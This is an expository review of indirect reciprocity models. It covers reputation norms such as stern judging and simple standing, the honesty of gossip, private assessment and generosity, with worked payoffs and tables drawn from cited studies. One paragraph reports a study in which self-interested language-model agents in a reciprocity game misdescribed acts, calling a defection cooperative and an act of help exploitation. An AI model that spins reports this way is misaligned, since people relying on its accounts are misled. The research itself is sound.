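Comparing the four second-order rules lets us rule out some other explanations for the poor results of misaligned norms. Complexity doesn't explain them, because simple standing and shunning are equally complex but produce very different levels of cooperation. Strictness doesn't either, because stern judging and image scoring each count two of the four possible acts as good. Santos and colleagues also obtained the same ranking at the top without selection between groups.

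These comparisons concern good donors who refuse to help bad recipients. Every leading-eight norm gives such donors a good reputation, and so do all the third-order norms that did best in the simulations above. When the donor is also bad, the evidence favors norms that don't reward the refusal. L7 is better than L4 at invading defectors, and L8 can be stronger than stern judging when b is low. L4 and stern judging are the aligned norms in these pairs, and they differ from L7 and L8 only in rewarding bad donors for this prescribed refusal. A norm gains most from rewarding justified refusals by people in good standing, and can gain from not rewarding people in bad standing for the same refusals.

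The penalty condition, and therefore consistency, can help or hurt a norm in these simulations, depending on whether assessment is public or private. Under public assessment, the best of the leading eight in the 2018 simulations were L2, L5, L6 and L8, all of which condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient. Under private assessment, with the population divided into groups, the successful norms were L1, L3 and L7, which approve of the same act. When observers disagree about the recipient, a norm that condemns helping bad recipients can make them disagree about the donor too.

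Alignment is harder to isolate when people can change their action rule. Image scoring is consistent with unconditional cooperation, so assigning image scoring to a simulated population doesn't make its norm misaligned. The norm becomes misaligned only if people start to discriminate, which they must do to keep defectors out.

Stern judging's success also depends on reliable information. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* simulated populations in which cheating makes reputations uncertain. Cooperation collapsed in every run under stern judging, usually early. It lasted longer under shunning, and under simple standing when b was high, but eventually disappeared in almost all of those runs.

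## Can gossip keep an aligned norm in force?

Most models of indirect reciprocity assume that observers report truthfully, apart from occasional honest mistakes. In real life, reputations spread largely through gossip, and gossipers can lie or keep quiet. Odouard and Price ask why anyone would report truthfully if nothing outside the game forces them to. Their answer starts from an aligned norm, but they show that alignment alone isn't enough.

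They require a reporting system in which everyone uses the same code, people share the relevant information they have, and the code distinguishes at least two kinds of conduct. Truthfulness here means following the common code, so someone who reports "good" when the code calls for "bad" is lying.

### Partners who tag each other

In their first model, an infinite population plays an endless series of rounds. In each round, everyone pairs up with a new partner and decides whether to help them. Each partner then tags the other with a 0 or a 1, which replaces the old tag and will be visible to the next partner. The digits have no preset meaning, and people can assign them by any rule they like.

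Odouard and Price test the stern discriminator, a strategy of helping partners tagged 1, refusing partners tagged 0, and assigning tags by stern judging. Suppose everyone follows it, with b = 3 and c = 1. Whatever tags people start with, they all obey the norm in the first round, so they are all tagged 1 in the second. From then on everyone helps and earns 2 per round, while a lone defector earns nothing once tagged 0.

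Less conspicuous mutants do better. Combining the four action rules that respond only to the partner's tag with the 16 second-order tagging rules gives 64 strategies. When everyone is tagged 1 and everyone helps, the only parts of a strategy that come into use are how to treat a partner tagged 1 and how to tag a partner who has helped such a person. Half of the strategies help partners tagged 1, and all of these earn exactly 2. The stern discriminator therefore ties with 31 others, any of which can spread by drift.

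Some of these rivals survive because a false report doesn't lower the reporter's payoff. The tag that Ana gives Ben affects what Ben earns next, but not what Ana earns. A "pushover", who acts like a discriminator but tags everybody 1, therefore does as well as a stern discriminator. Others survive because the situation in which they would act differently never arises. For example, an unconditional cooperator would help a partner tagged 0, but she never meets one.

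Both kinds of mutant are harmless until defectors arrive. If a share s of the population are pushovers, a lone defector leaves a fraction s of his encounters with a 1. He therefore earns 3s on average, which is more than 2 once pushovers exceed two thirds of the population. The same threshold applies if unconditional cooperators have drifted in instead. This kind of drift wiped out most cooperation in simulations by Xu and colleagues, where people could choose how to judge.

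### Observers who tag the reporters

The second model adds a penalty for lying. In each round, a person becomes an observer with probability p and otherwise plays as before. Each observer watches one other person, who may be a player or another observer, and nobody has more than one observer. The observer compares the tag this person gave with the tag she would have given. She tags the person 1 if the two tags match, and 0 if they differ or the person stayed silent. Her tag replaces any tag the person has just received for acting.

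Suppose Ben refuses to help Ana, whose tag is 1, and Ana covers for him by tagging him 1. If Cleo is watching Ana, she tags Ana 0, and Ana's next partner refuses to help her. Cleo has a reason to do this because Dev may be watching her, and he would tag her 0 for letting the false report pass. In an earlier version, nobody watched the observers, and reviewers objected that nothing explained the observers' diligence. The chains of observers are usually short, with an average of 0.11 observers above each person when p = 0.1, but nobody can be sure that they are unobserved.

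The norm now rewards the reports it prescribes as well as the acts. But in a population without mistakes there would be no bad conduct to report, so parts of the norm would still go untested. Odouard and Price therefore let people make errors both when they act and when they tag, which produces some wrongful refusals and some people tagged 0. The unconditional cooperator then wastes help on people tagged 0, and the pushover fails to condemn partners she should condemn. Any finite sequence of events happens sooner or later, so a strategy that differs from the norm in any situation that a person can remember will eventually lead to different behavior and do worse as a result.

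### What each departure costs

Suppose that p = 0.1 and that a payoff in the next round is worth 0.95 as much as the same payoff now. Odouard and Price combine the two kinds of error into an effective error, the chance that the tagger writes the wrong digit or the next partner does the opposite of what the digit calls for, but not both, since two mistakes cancel. Suppose also that the effective error is 0.05, or about 2.6% for each kind if they are equally common.

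Someone who follows the norm then receives help from the next partner with probability 0.95, and someone tagged for a departure receives it with probability 0.05. The difference is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. But the person may not play in the next round. With probability 0.9 she does, and bears the loss. With probability 0.1 × 0.9 she becomes an observer whom nobody watches, so she keeps the tag for another round. In the remaining cases a new tag replaces it. The expected cost of being tagged for a departure, T, is therefore

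T = 0.9 × 0.95 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 × T

which gives T = 2.52. In general, with k as the discount factor and e as the effective error,

T = (1 − p)k(1 − 2e)b / [1 − p(1 − p)k]

A player's tag depends on her act with probability 0.9, when nobody is watching her, and on her report with probability 0.1. This gives the full cost of each departure:

| Departure | Immediate cost | Expected later cost | Total |
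|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a partner tagged 1 | −1 | 0.9 × 2.52 = 2.27 | 1.27 |
| Helping a partner tagged 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 2.52 = 2.27 | 3.27 |
| Reporting falsely, or not at all | 0 | 0.1 × 2.52 = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Observers who report falsely also lose 0.25, since they have the same chance of being watched. This small penalty is enough because observers give up nothing by telling the truth, so any positive penalty leaves a liar worse off. The penalty for a wrongful refusal, however, has to exceed the 1 that the refuser saves.

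More observation can weaken the incentive to help. With p = 0.3, the loss from a false report is 0.67, but the loss from a wrongful refusal falls to 0.57. Whenever an observer tags Ben for his report, he gets no tag for his act, so a defector who reports honestly can end up with a 1. In this example, helping is worthwhile only if p is below 0.45. With the other numbers unchanged, the effective error has to be below 0.30 and the discount factor above 0.44.

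Observers can't fix a misaligned norm. If discriminators tagged by image scoring, helping a partner tagged 0 would break the norm but still bring a net gain of 1.27 (2.27 from the better tag, minus the cost of 1). Truthful reporting would only make that reward more certain.

To complete the proof, Odouard and Price rule out departures from the norm that lose now but create a better opportunity later. Ana would like to meet partners tagged 0, because the norm lets her refuse them and save c. But she can't influence their tags, which depend on their own past. Her conduct can change her own tag and how her partner treats her, but following the norm is the best reply whatever these are. Every alternative, however complicated, therefore earns strictly less than the stern discriminator.

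### How a dissenter changes other people's behaviour

A gossiper who disagrees with the norm can change other people's behavior as well as her own. Suppose Dev has a 0 and Ben refuses him, as the norm requires. Dev thinks all refusals are bad, so he tags Ben 0. Cleo, who follows the norm, now refuses Ben, though by the norm he deserved a 1. Odouard and Price say that a dissenting reporter "pollutes" the information everyone else relies on, and that a norm which is stable when people observe each other directly may not be when they gossip.

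Alignment limits this damage. Cleo earns a 1 for refusing Ben, so the mistake doesn't hurt her reputation as it would under image scoring, and Ben can recover his by helping his next partner. But he has still lost Cleo's help, and cooperation can break down if there are too many reporters like Dev.

### How far the proof reaches

Odouard and Price prove analytically that certain conditions are sufficient. They didn't simulate the model, and they assume an infinite population in which nearly everyone is already a stern discriminator. They don't show how a population would reach that state. The mirror-image norm, under which people help those tagged 0, is equally stable. Odouard and Price leave it to later work to find the other stable states and how likely a population is to reach each.

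The assumption of an infinite population matters for the pushover because her disadvantage is small. With errors of 2.6%, people help each other in about 93% of encounters and earn 1.85 on average. A pushover's partner breaks the norm in 2.6% of encounters, and covering for him lowers her payoff by 0.25 each time, so she loses about 0.006 per encounter. This loss is enough to eliminate her strategy in an infinite population. In a population of 50, under the copying rule from the evolutionary simulations with β = 1, her strategy would take over with probability 1.7%, compared with 2% for a neutral mutant. In a population of 1,000, her chance would be about a hundredth of a neutral mutant's.

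Odouard and Price also argue that a third strategy would struggle to exploit one that differed from theirs only in some extremely rare situation, because a lone invader couldn't create that situation. This is plausible for situations that depend on several other people's errors. But a defector can easily create the situation in which pushovers judge wrongly, just by refusing someone. Errors keep this part of the norm in use, but perhaps not often enough in a small community.

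Odouard and Price also assume that reporters don't know whether anyone is watching. They think that little depends on this, because a false report brings the reporter no benefit, so even a slight suspicion of being watched is enough to keep her honest. They also defend using a single tagger. Several taggers would make the average tag more accurate, they argue, so one tagger is the hardest case. That follows if taggers make independent mistakes, but not if the taggers hold different opinions of the person whom the donor helped or refused.

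The observers also enforce agreement rather than accuracy, because each one checks only whether she would have given the same tag. If the common code required people to call every refusal by a powerful family justified, a witness who called one unjustified would get a 0. The mechanism can keep an aligned norm in force, but it would do the same for many other norms.

### When a lie pays

The claim that lying brings no benefit assumes the reporter has no stake in anyone else's reputation. Suppose Ben wrongly refuses Ana, but she tags him 1 because he is her friend. By the formulas above, Ben gains 0.9 × 2.52 = 2.27 from the lie and Ana loses 0.25, so she does better by lying if she values a gain to him at more than a ninth of an equal gain to herself. First cousins share an eighth of their genes through common ancestors, so on the usual biological account of kinship, Ana should lie for a cousin.

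*Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* works out a general rule across four games. A gossiper should always be honest if honesty affects both the receiver and the target in ways that suit her stake in each, and always lie if it works against her stake in both. In mixed cases, her best choice depends on the payoffs.

Dores Cruz, van der Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Nasty and Noble Notes*, tested how people respond to such stakes. They put 378 students in groups of three for 24 rounds. One student, the target, chose whether to cooperate with another, the receiver. The third, the gossiper, saw the choice and could tell the receiver about it, truthfully or not, before the receiver replied. The gossiper's payoff was either random, equal to the target's or equal to the receiver's.

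| Gossiper's payoff | False reports about cooperators | False reports about defectors | All false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 11.1% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| equal to the target's | 17.1% | 59.4% | 40.4% |
| equal to the receiver's | 10.9% | 16.0% | 13.6% |

Gossipers who shared the target's payoff lied to protect most of the defectors they reported on. Those who shared the receiver's payoff could have gained by falsely accusing cooperators of defecting, but they did so no more often than gossipers with nothing at stake. Gossipers also stayed silent in about a third of all rounds, which Odouard and Price's norm would punish as lying.

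The review *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* calls for research on how much dishonesty a reputation system can bear before it fails. Dores Cruz and colleagues provide realistic rates to try in the running example. Suppose that tags were as unreliable as the reports in their experiment, that the next partner always acted on the tags, and that nobody stayed silent. With the error rates of gossipers who had no stake, a wrongful refusal would still leave the refuser 0.54 worse off. With the rates of gossipers who shared the target's payoff, the refuser would gain 0.41, and cooperation would break down. However, the experiment had no observers to punish liars, and such punishment might have lowered both rates.

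False gossip does less harm if it is occasional and follows no pattern. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) placed self-interested agents built on language models in a game of indirect reciprocity and let them say whatever they liked about one another. One agent praised a defection as the kind of cooperation that benefits everyone, and another condemned an act of help as exploitation. Cooperation still stayed high, because the agents typically praised cooperation and criticised defection. However, in a 2024 model by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues, more random noise in gossip meant that people had to gossip for longer to stabilise cooperation, according to *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024).

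Even without friends or relatives, a reporter in a finite population has some stake in other people's reputations, because she may meet them again or meet someone they have influenced. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, built a learning agent that estimates how its gossip about one person will change the behaviour of others and, eventually, its own payoff. The other members of the population follow fixed versions of simple standing or stern judging. The agent learned to adapt both its acts and its gossip to the situation, and reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. A selfish gossiper can therefore fit into a cooperative population even when, as in this model, nobody judges its gossip. But the other members couldn't change their strategies, so the experiment doesn't test whether their norm would survive if everyone gossiped this way.

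### Do people reward honest reporters?

The remedy for false reports works only if people treat honest reporters better than liars. Fonseca and Peters tested this with a trust game in *Is It Costly to Deceive?*. In the game, an investor sends tokens to an agent, the tokens triple, and the agent decides how many to return. Investors first received gossip about the agent from another investor, and later decided how many tokens to entrust to the gossiper.

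When the choices were hypothetical, the 82 participants mostly behaved as the theory requires. They sent about 1.5 fewer tokens to gossipers who had praised an untrustworthy agent than to those who had told the truth about one, and about 2.2 fewer to gossipers who had maligned a trustworthy agent.

In the second experiment, 160 students wrote the gossip themselves and played for real money, with a bonus for the top earners. Of 3,680 messages, 36% were lies. Once investors had dealt with the agent, 62% of their judgments about whether the gossip was true were correct. This accuracy would be good enough for Odouard and Price's mechanism, since a slight penalty is enough to deter a reporter who has nothing to gain from lying.

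The difficulty lay in how the students treated the people who brought bad news. Out of ten tokens, they sent on average:

| Gossip about the agent | Trustworthy agent | Untrustworthy agent |
|---|---|---|
| truthful | 5.85 | 2.80 |
| falsely positive | 4.00 | 4.36 |
| falsely negative | 3.46 | 5.00 |

Gossipers who told the truth about an untrustworthy agent received less than those who falsely praised one. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the table rests on one decision per student, with only 22 cases of false praise for an untrustworthy agent. The cells for false praise of a trustworthy agent and false criticism of an untrustworthy one contain three and five cases. Still, an aligned norm depends most on truthful reports of bad conduct, because without them a defector keeps his good reputation. Fonseca and Peters found that students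 sent more to gossipers they believed, but students also sent more to gossipers with good news.

Their investors have to infer a lie from how the agent treats them, and may resent the messenger for a poor result, whereas Odouard and Price's observers see the original encounter and only have to compare two tags. A community with independent witnesses might therefore do better than these students did.

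### Why report at all?

Honest reporting may also take time and effort. In the running example, silence becomes the better choice if reporting lowers the reporter's payoff by more than 0.25. *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, by Santos, Pacheco and Santos, identifies another incentive to report. In its mathematical model, only the recipient can report what the donor did, and reporting lowers her payoff. Donors can usually tell in advance whether a recipient will report.

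A donor gains nothing by helping someone who won't report it, so donors learn to help only good recipients who report. Reporting then brings a net benefit because it attracts help. With 50 people, b = 5 and c = 1, this sustained cooperation under stern judging and, to a lesser extent, simple standing, the two rules aligned with the discriminator. Under image scoring and shunning, cooperation never rose above 20%. Stern judging still supported some cooperation when reporting reduced a player's payoff by a fifth as much as helping did and donors misjudged the recipient's intentions about 10% of the time.

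Gossipers may attract help in a similar way when they talk about everyone, not only their own partners. Stanford CDDRL's *Simulating Gossip as a Means of Conveying Information and Boosting Cooperation* describes simulations in which otherwise selfish agents cooperate with gossipers to protect their own reputations. Xinyue Pan, who led the work, told The Stanford Daily that agents in the model either always gossip or never do, and that gossip helps cooperation only if people give more weight to reliable information. In both this model and the one with costly reports, people have a reason to speak but no reason to be honest. In Odouard and Price's model, the observers give them a reason to be honest.

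## What happens when observers disagree about reputations?

Under private assessment, honest observers who follow the same norm can disagree about a person because one of them missed or misjudged an encounter. If Ana and Cleo disagree about Ben, Ana can treat him as the norm prescribes and still lose her good reputation with Cleo.

So the reward condition protects Ana only if the observer shares her opinion of Ben. Stern judging and simple standing are both aligned with the discriminator, but they treat disagreement differently:

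| Ana thinks Ben is | Cleo thinks Ben is | Ana's act | Cleo's verdict under stern judging | Cleo's verdict under simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | help | good | good |
| good | bad | help | bad | good |
| bad | good | refuse | bad | bad |
| bad | bad | refuse | good | good |

Under stern judging, Cleo approves of Ana exactly when they agree about Ben. Under simple standing, she also approves when Ana helps Ben and Cleo thinks he is bad. The two rules differ here because stern judging meets the penalty condition, which requires Cleo to condemn Ana for helping someone Cleo thinks is bad. Cleo can't tell whether Ana broke the norm or followed it based on a different opinion of Ben.

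### When opinions are independent

The calculations are easiest when Ana's and Cleo's opinions of Ben are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) shows that opinions are independent if the population is large and a single random observer sees each encounter. If several people watch the same encounter, independence is only an approximation.

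Let h be the share of opinions that are good, and suppose observers assign the wrong reputation 1% of the time. Ana and Cleo agree about Ben with probability h² + (1 − h)², and disagree with probability 2h(1 − h). Under stern judging, the settled share therefore satisfies

h = 0.99[h² + (1 − h)²] + 0.01 × 2h(1 − h)

For any error rate above zero and below one half, the only solution between 0 and 1 is h = ½. When 1% of opinions are bad, two people disagree about a third person about 2% of the time. Each disagreement produces a new bad opinion, so bad opinions roughly double each time people renew their opinions. If everyone starts out good, 97% of opinions are good after two renewals, 77% after five and 50% after eight.

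Under simple standing, a donor who follows the norm looks bad only if she refuses someone the observer thinks is good, which happens with probability h(1 − h). So

h = 0.99[1 − h(1 − h)] + 0.01 × h(1 − h)

which gives h = 0.91. That is much better than one half, but a 1% error rate still makes 9% of opinions bad. When errors are rare, the share of bad opinions is roughly the square root of the error rate, so even one error in 10,000 makes about 1% of opinions bad.

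The same method works for the other two familiar rules:

| Assessment rule | Reward condition | Penalty condition | Good opinions, public assessment | Good opinions, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | holds | fails | 99% | 91% |
| Stern judging | holds | holds | 99% | 50% |
| Image scoring | fails | fails | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | fails | holds | 50% | 1% |

Image scoring loses nothing, because its observers ignore the recipient's reputation. The two rules that condemn helping someone with a bad reputation each lose 49 percentage points. Among discriminators, meeting the penalty condition does much harm when observers form their opinions independently, although it did almost none under public assessment.

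### Why independent opinions remove the reason to discriminate

Simple standing keeps most opinions good, but it isn't stable here either. Ana benefits from helping Ben only if it improves what other people think of her, and that depends on their opinions of Ben. When opinions are independent, she can't predict theirs from her own, so helping him improves her reputation by the same amount on average whether she thinks he is good or bad. Every second-order rule has this problem then, and image scoring has it even under public assessment.

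With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% assessment error, helping under simple standing raises the chance of a good opinion by 0.89. This is worth 2.67, so Ana gains 1.67 by helping anyone at all. Under stern judging, half the observers want her to help Ben and the other half want her to refuse. Helping then does nothing for her reputation on average, and she does best by refusing everyone. The payoffs from one turn as donor and one as recipient are:

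| Residents' assessment rule | Discriminator (resident) | Lone unconditional cooperator | Lone unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Simple standing | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.30 |

Murase and Hilbe prove that, for every second-order norm, unconditional cooperation or unconditional defection is a best reply to the residents. Conditional cooperation is a poor reply except under the forgiving version of image scoring in which helping and refusing yield the same payoff. In that case, every mutant does as well as the residents and can spread by drift. Therefore, no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent.

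This also applies to more complex norms, including third-order norms and norms with more than two grades of reputation. If residents help 91% of the time, others can't tell a resident from a mutant who ignores reputations and helps a random 91% of recipients. The mutant earns the same as a resident, even as her strategy becomes more common.

The proof covers only two strategies at a time, so it doesn't rule out a stable mixture of several. Earlier models suggest that simple standing and unconditional cooperation can coexist and keep out defectors. Murase and Hilbe note that nobody knows whether such a mixture would survive a wider range of mutants, such as people who help at random. Cooperation might also survive with independent opinions if something else supports it, such as a population divided into groups.

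### When everyone watches the same encounters

Under stern judging, people can disagree about someone even when they watch the same encounter. Suppose Cleo and Dev both watch Ana's encounter with Ben. Whatever Ana does, they will agree about her if they already agree about Ben, and disagree otherwise. Only a mistake by exactly one of them changes this, which happens 1.98% of the time at a 1% error rate.

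Disagreement therefore passes from recipient to donor, as a bad reputation does under image scoring, and also settles at one half. If everyone agrees at the start, two observers disagree about a given person 17% of the time after each person has been a donor ten times, and 43% of the time after fifty.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, consider a large population in which some fraction of people watch each encounter. They prove that under stern judging, half of all opinions end up good unless everyone sees every encounter and nobody ever misjudges one. In their simulation of 100 people, each encounter had about 99 observers, who made assessment errors 1% of the time. Nearly everyone still agreed about each person after 50 encounters, but opinions looked random after 5,000.

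Simple standing can repair a disagreement about Ana's reputation. If she helps Ben, everyone who sees it thinks well of her, including people who think badly of him. To find out how much this matters, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, analysed a large population of discriminators who all watch every encounter. They tested each of the 16 second-order assessment rules against rare mutants using each of the other 15.

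Only simple standing, shunning, and the rule that makes everyone bad could be evolutionarily stable. Under simple standing, the share of encounters that end in help is about 1 minus twice the error rate, or 98% with a 1% error rate. Under shunning, the share is about equal to the error rate. Stern judging is never stable, because its followers think well of half their own kind and also of half the people who judge everyone bad. Those people receive as much help as anyone else but give almost none, because they think everyone is bad.

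With a 10% assessment error, simple standing resisted every other rule when b was 3c. Image scoring could invade it when b was 1.1c or less, and the rule that rates everyone as good could invade it when b was 20c or more.

### The leading eight under private assessment

Those mutants differed from the residents only in how they judged. Even the most lenient of them sometimes thought badly of someone by mistake and then refused to help. An unconditional cooperator is a more dangerous invader because she helps everyone, whatever she thinks of them.

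Suppose assessment errors are rare, everyone watches every encounter, and the residents follow simple standing. With a 1% error rate, residents have a bad opinion of each other about 2% of the time, but of an unconditional cooperator only 1% of the time. Compared with a resident, she helps in an extra 2% of encounters, losing 0.02c, and receives help in an extra 1%, gaining 0.01b. She does better than the residents whenever b is more than 2c. In the running example b is 3c, so simple standing isn't stable even when everyone watches.

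Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, tested all eight norms against unconditional cooperators and defectors under these conditions. The norms fall into three groups, according to how observers judge people who help a bad recipient:

| Norms | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when errors are rare | Resists both invaders |
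|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L3, L4, L7 | good | depends on the norm | nearly full | if b/c is between 1 and 2 |
| L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | over a wider range of b/c |
| L6 (stern judging), L8 | bad | bad | half or less | L6 never; L8 only if b/c is very high |

These groups depend mostly on whether a good donor keeps her good reputation after helping someone the observer thinks is bad. Approving of her prevents disagreement from spreading, but it also lets unconditional cooperators keep good reputations. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies the same judgment as the main factor in how fast each of the leading eight recovers from a single disagreement, in a model where reputations vary continuously. Alignment doesn't explain the groups. L7 is misaligned but does as well as L1, L3 and L4, which are aligned, and the two consistent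 norms, L2 and L6, are in different groups.

L2 applies the same strict rule to good donors as stern judging, but it does much better because any help from a bad donor earns a good reputation. When a donor helps, observers who thought badly of her all come to think well of her, whatever they think of the recipient. Under stern judging, those who disagree about the recipient would also disagree about her.

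Alignment does affect what people think of themselves. A donor judges her own act using the same opinion of the recipient that she acted on, so if she follows an aligned norm correctly, she approves of her act even when others don't. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that self-images are lower under L7 and L8, and attribute this to the one situation in which these norms condemn the action they prescribe.

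Resisting an invasion is also easier than becoming common in the first place. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated 50 people who could imitate each other's strategies. In each simulation, one of the leading eight competed with unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. Each bystander saw an encounter with probability 0.9 and misread what the donor did 5% of the time. The benefit b was 5c.

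The population spent less than 1% of its time at L3, L4, L5 or L6, and less than a third at L1 or L7. L8 was fairly common, but its followers thought everyone was bad and never helped. Only L2 usually prevailed, and even then cooperation rarely exceeded 65% when Hilbe and colleagues varied the benefit, the error rate and the share of encounters that people saw.

The results for L1 and L7 fit the stability analysis, although the two models treat errors differently. A benefit of 5c is well above the range in which these norms resist unconditional cooperators. In the simulations, unconditional cooperators invaded them, and defectors then replaced the cooperators. L3 to L6 failed because they could hardly ever displace defectors, who earn good reputations under these norms by refusing to help one another. In mixed populations, followers of L3 and L4 considered 31% of defectors good, followers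 of L5 42%, and stern judges 50%.

### How much agreement is enough?

Real communities usually fall between full agreement and independent opinions. Murase and Hilbe measure agreement by the probability that Cleo thinks Ben is good, given what Ana thinks of him. This probability is h_G if Ana thinks he is good and h_B if she thinks he is bad. Under public assessment, h_G is 1 and h_B is 0. If opinions are independent, both equal h.

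Ana's own opinion is now a partial guide to how observers will judge her. For an assessment error rate μ, her net gain from helping Ben is

stern judging: b(1 − 2μ)(2p − 1) − c

simple standing: b(1 − 2μ)p − c

where p is h_G if she thinks he is good and h_B if she thinks he is bad. Discriminating is the best reply if she gains by helping people she thinks are good and loses by helping people she thinks are bad.

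With b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error, discrimination requires h_G to be above 0.67 under stern judging and above about 0.995 under simple standing. Simple standing needs far more agreement because it is harder under that norm to stop Ana from helping people she thinks are bad. If many observers think well of those people, she protects her reputation by helping them, and simple standing, unlike stern judging, never penalises her for it.

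Gossip can supply the agreement. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, people repeatedly copy one another's opinions, and Murase and Hilbe give the effect as

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ)

where τ measures how long people gossip. The factor e^(−τ) is the share of disagreement that remains, compared with independent opinions. Combining this with the formulas above gives:

| Disagreement that remains | Stern judging: good opinions | Stern judging: best reply | Simple standing: good opinions | Simple standing: best reply |
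|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | refuse everyone | 91% | help everyone |
| 75% | 66% | discriminate | 97% | help everyone |
| 50% | 91% | discriminate | 98% | help everyone |
| 25% | 98% | discriminate | 99% | discriminate |
| 0% | 99% | discriminate | 99% | discriminate |

Gossip has to remove only 17% of the disagreement to make stern judging stable, but about 65% to make simple standing stable. So consistency helps when people partly agree, because it deters them from helping everyone regardless of reputation, but it also lowers cooperation until agreement is high. When gossip has removed a quarter of the disagreement, stern judging is stable, but only about two thirds of opinions are good.

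This comparison extends the earlier results on consistency, which assumed public assessment. But mutants can still change only how they act, and Murase and Hilbe point out that a mutant whose way of judging produces more agreement might invade.

The norm also affects how much people agree. When 100 people all watch every encounter and misjudge 2% of acts, h_G is about 0.98 under simple standing but only 0.5 under stern judging. Simple standing therefore produces most of the agreement itself, whereas stern judging needs another source, such as gossip. Murase and Hilbe find that the source of agreement doesn't affect stability, so a public institution that announces reputations would work as well as gossip if it produced the same h and h_G. They suggest that the difficulty of reaching agreement in large groups may limit the size of cooperative groups.

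Radzvilavicius and colleagues propose a different remedy, empathy, which changes how observers judge instead of making their opinions agree. Empathetic observers judge a donor using the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of their own. If Ana refused to help Ben because she thought he was bad, an empathetic Cleo would approve even if Cleo thought he was good, so the reward condition would hold again.

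### Finer reputation scores

When reputations can only be good or bad, one misjudged act can give a good person a bad reputation. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) let each observer keep a score from −5 to +5 for everyone else. Observers add a point for an act they approve of and subtract one for an act they condemn. A score of zero or more counts as good. The norms stay the same, but an established good reputation can survive several mistakes.

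The simulations otherwise used the same three-way competition, benefit and error rate as those of Hilbe and colleagues. The population now spent more than 80% of its time at L1, L2 or L7, whichever was available, and almost 70% at L8. Cooperation stayed at around 85% under L1, L2 and L7 even when observers misperceived 10% of acts.

L3 to L6 still lost to defectors, because finer scores correct mistakes but don't change what a norm approves of. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a norm can succeed with private and unreliable information only if it never approves of one bad person refusing to help another.

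Among the leading eight, only L1 and L2 meet this requirement and are aligned. Under both norms, bad donors should help everyone, so a bad donor who refuses to help violates the norm.

A moderate number of grades produced the most cooperation. A long scale protects people from misjudgement but delays the recognition of defectors, who receive help in the meantime. For L2, moving from two grades to three cut the time the population spent at the norm from 89% to 46%. The good results also come from competition with only two other strategies, in populations where everyone uses the same scale.

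### Generosity

Forgiveness seems a natural response to unreliable information, and it works well in direct reciprocity. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) tested two forms of it in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*. A generous judge sometimes assigns a good reputation when the norm prescribes a bad one, and a generous donor sometimes helps when the norm prescribes refusal.

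The first two columns below come from a population with equal shares of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and L1 players, with a 5% perception error and a 5% chance of generosity. The last column comes from evolutionary simulations with the same three strategies.

| Version of L1 | L1 followers who seem bad to each other | Defectors who seem good to L1 followers | Time the population spends at unconditional defection |
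|---|---|---|---|
| no generosity | 11.6% | 7.5% | 65.8% |
| generous judging | 12.5% | 13.9% | 78.6% |
| generous acting | 10.9% | 7.4% | 67.0% |

Generous judging makes L1's followers think worse of each other. If Cleo privately forgives a defector, nobody else knows, and she then condemns Ana for refusing to help him. Even without perception errors, such disagreements make 4.1% of L1's followers seem bad to one another, compared with none if nobody is generous.

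Generous acting avoids this problem because other people can see the help. It slightly improved opinions among L1's followers, but they also helped defectors, and defection became a little more common overall. Only L7 gained from generous acting, with its share of the population's time rising from 24.3% to 27.4%. The best probability of acting generously was about 8%. Generous judging reduced cooperation under L1, L2 and L7, the only three norms that could evolve.

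Schmid and colleagues explain why generosity works better with simpler norms. A generous donor gives up c in either case, but under image scoring she always earns approval, while under the leading eight she may lose her reputation with observers who think the recipient didn't deserve help.

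## Do people approve of refusing to help the bad?

Every leading-eight norm approves of good donors who refuse to help bad recipients. If real people don't approve, discriminators risk losing help when they refuse to help the bad, as happens under image scoring. If people's norms are consistent in Peña and colleagues' sense, those who refuse to help the bad should also approve of others who do the same.

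To test whether people approve of refusing to help the bad, an experiment has to measure how people act towards bad recipients separately from how they judge others who refuse them. It also has to record whether people check whom a donor refused, because otherwise they can't tell a justified refusal from any other.

Whom people help doesn't show whether they approve of refusing to help the bad. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an early experiment in which Swiss students could give up 2 francs so that another student received 4, after seeing that student's earlier decisions. In seven of eight groups, the students who were given money had helped more, on average, than those who were given none. The students discriminated, but people who discriminate can judge one another by any of the familiar rules.

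The rules make different predictions about a donor whom nobody has judged before. Under the Staying norm of Sasaki and colleagues, listed in the table, a donor's reputation doesn't change when the recipient is bad, so a donor with no earlier judgment would remain somewhere between good and bad.

| Effect on the donor's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
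| Refusing a bad recipient, compared with refusing a good one | same | better | better | better |
| Helping a bad recipient, compared with helping a good one | same | same | worse | worse |
| Refusing a bad recipient, compared with helping one | worse | same | better | same |

### Do people still help those who refuse the bad?

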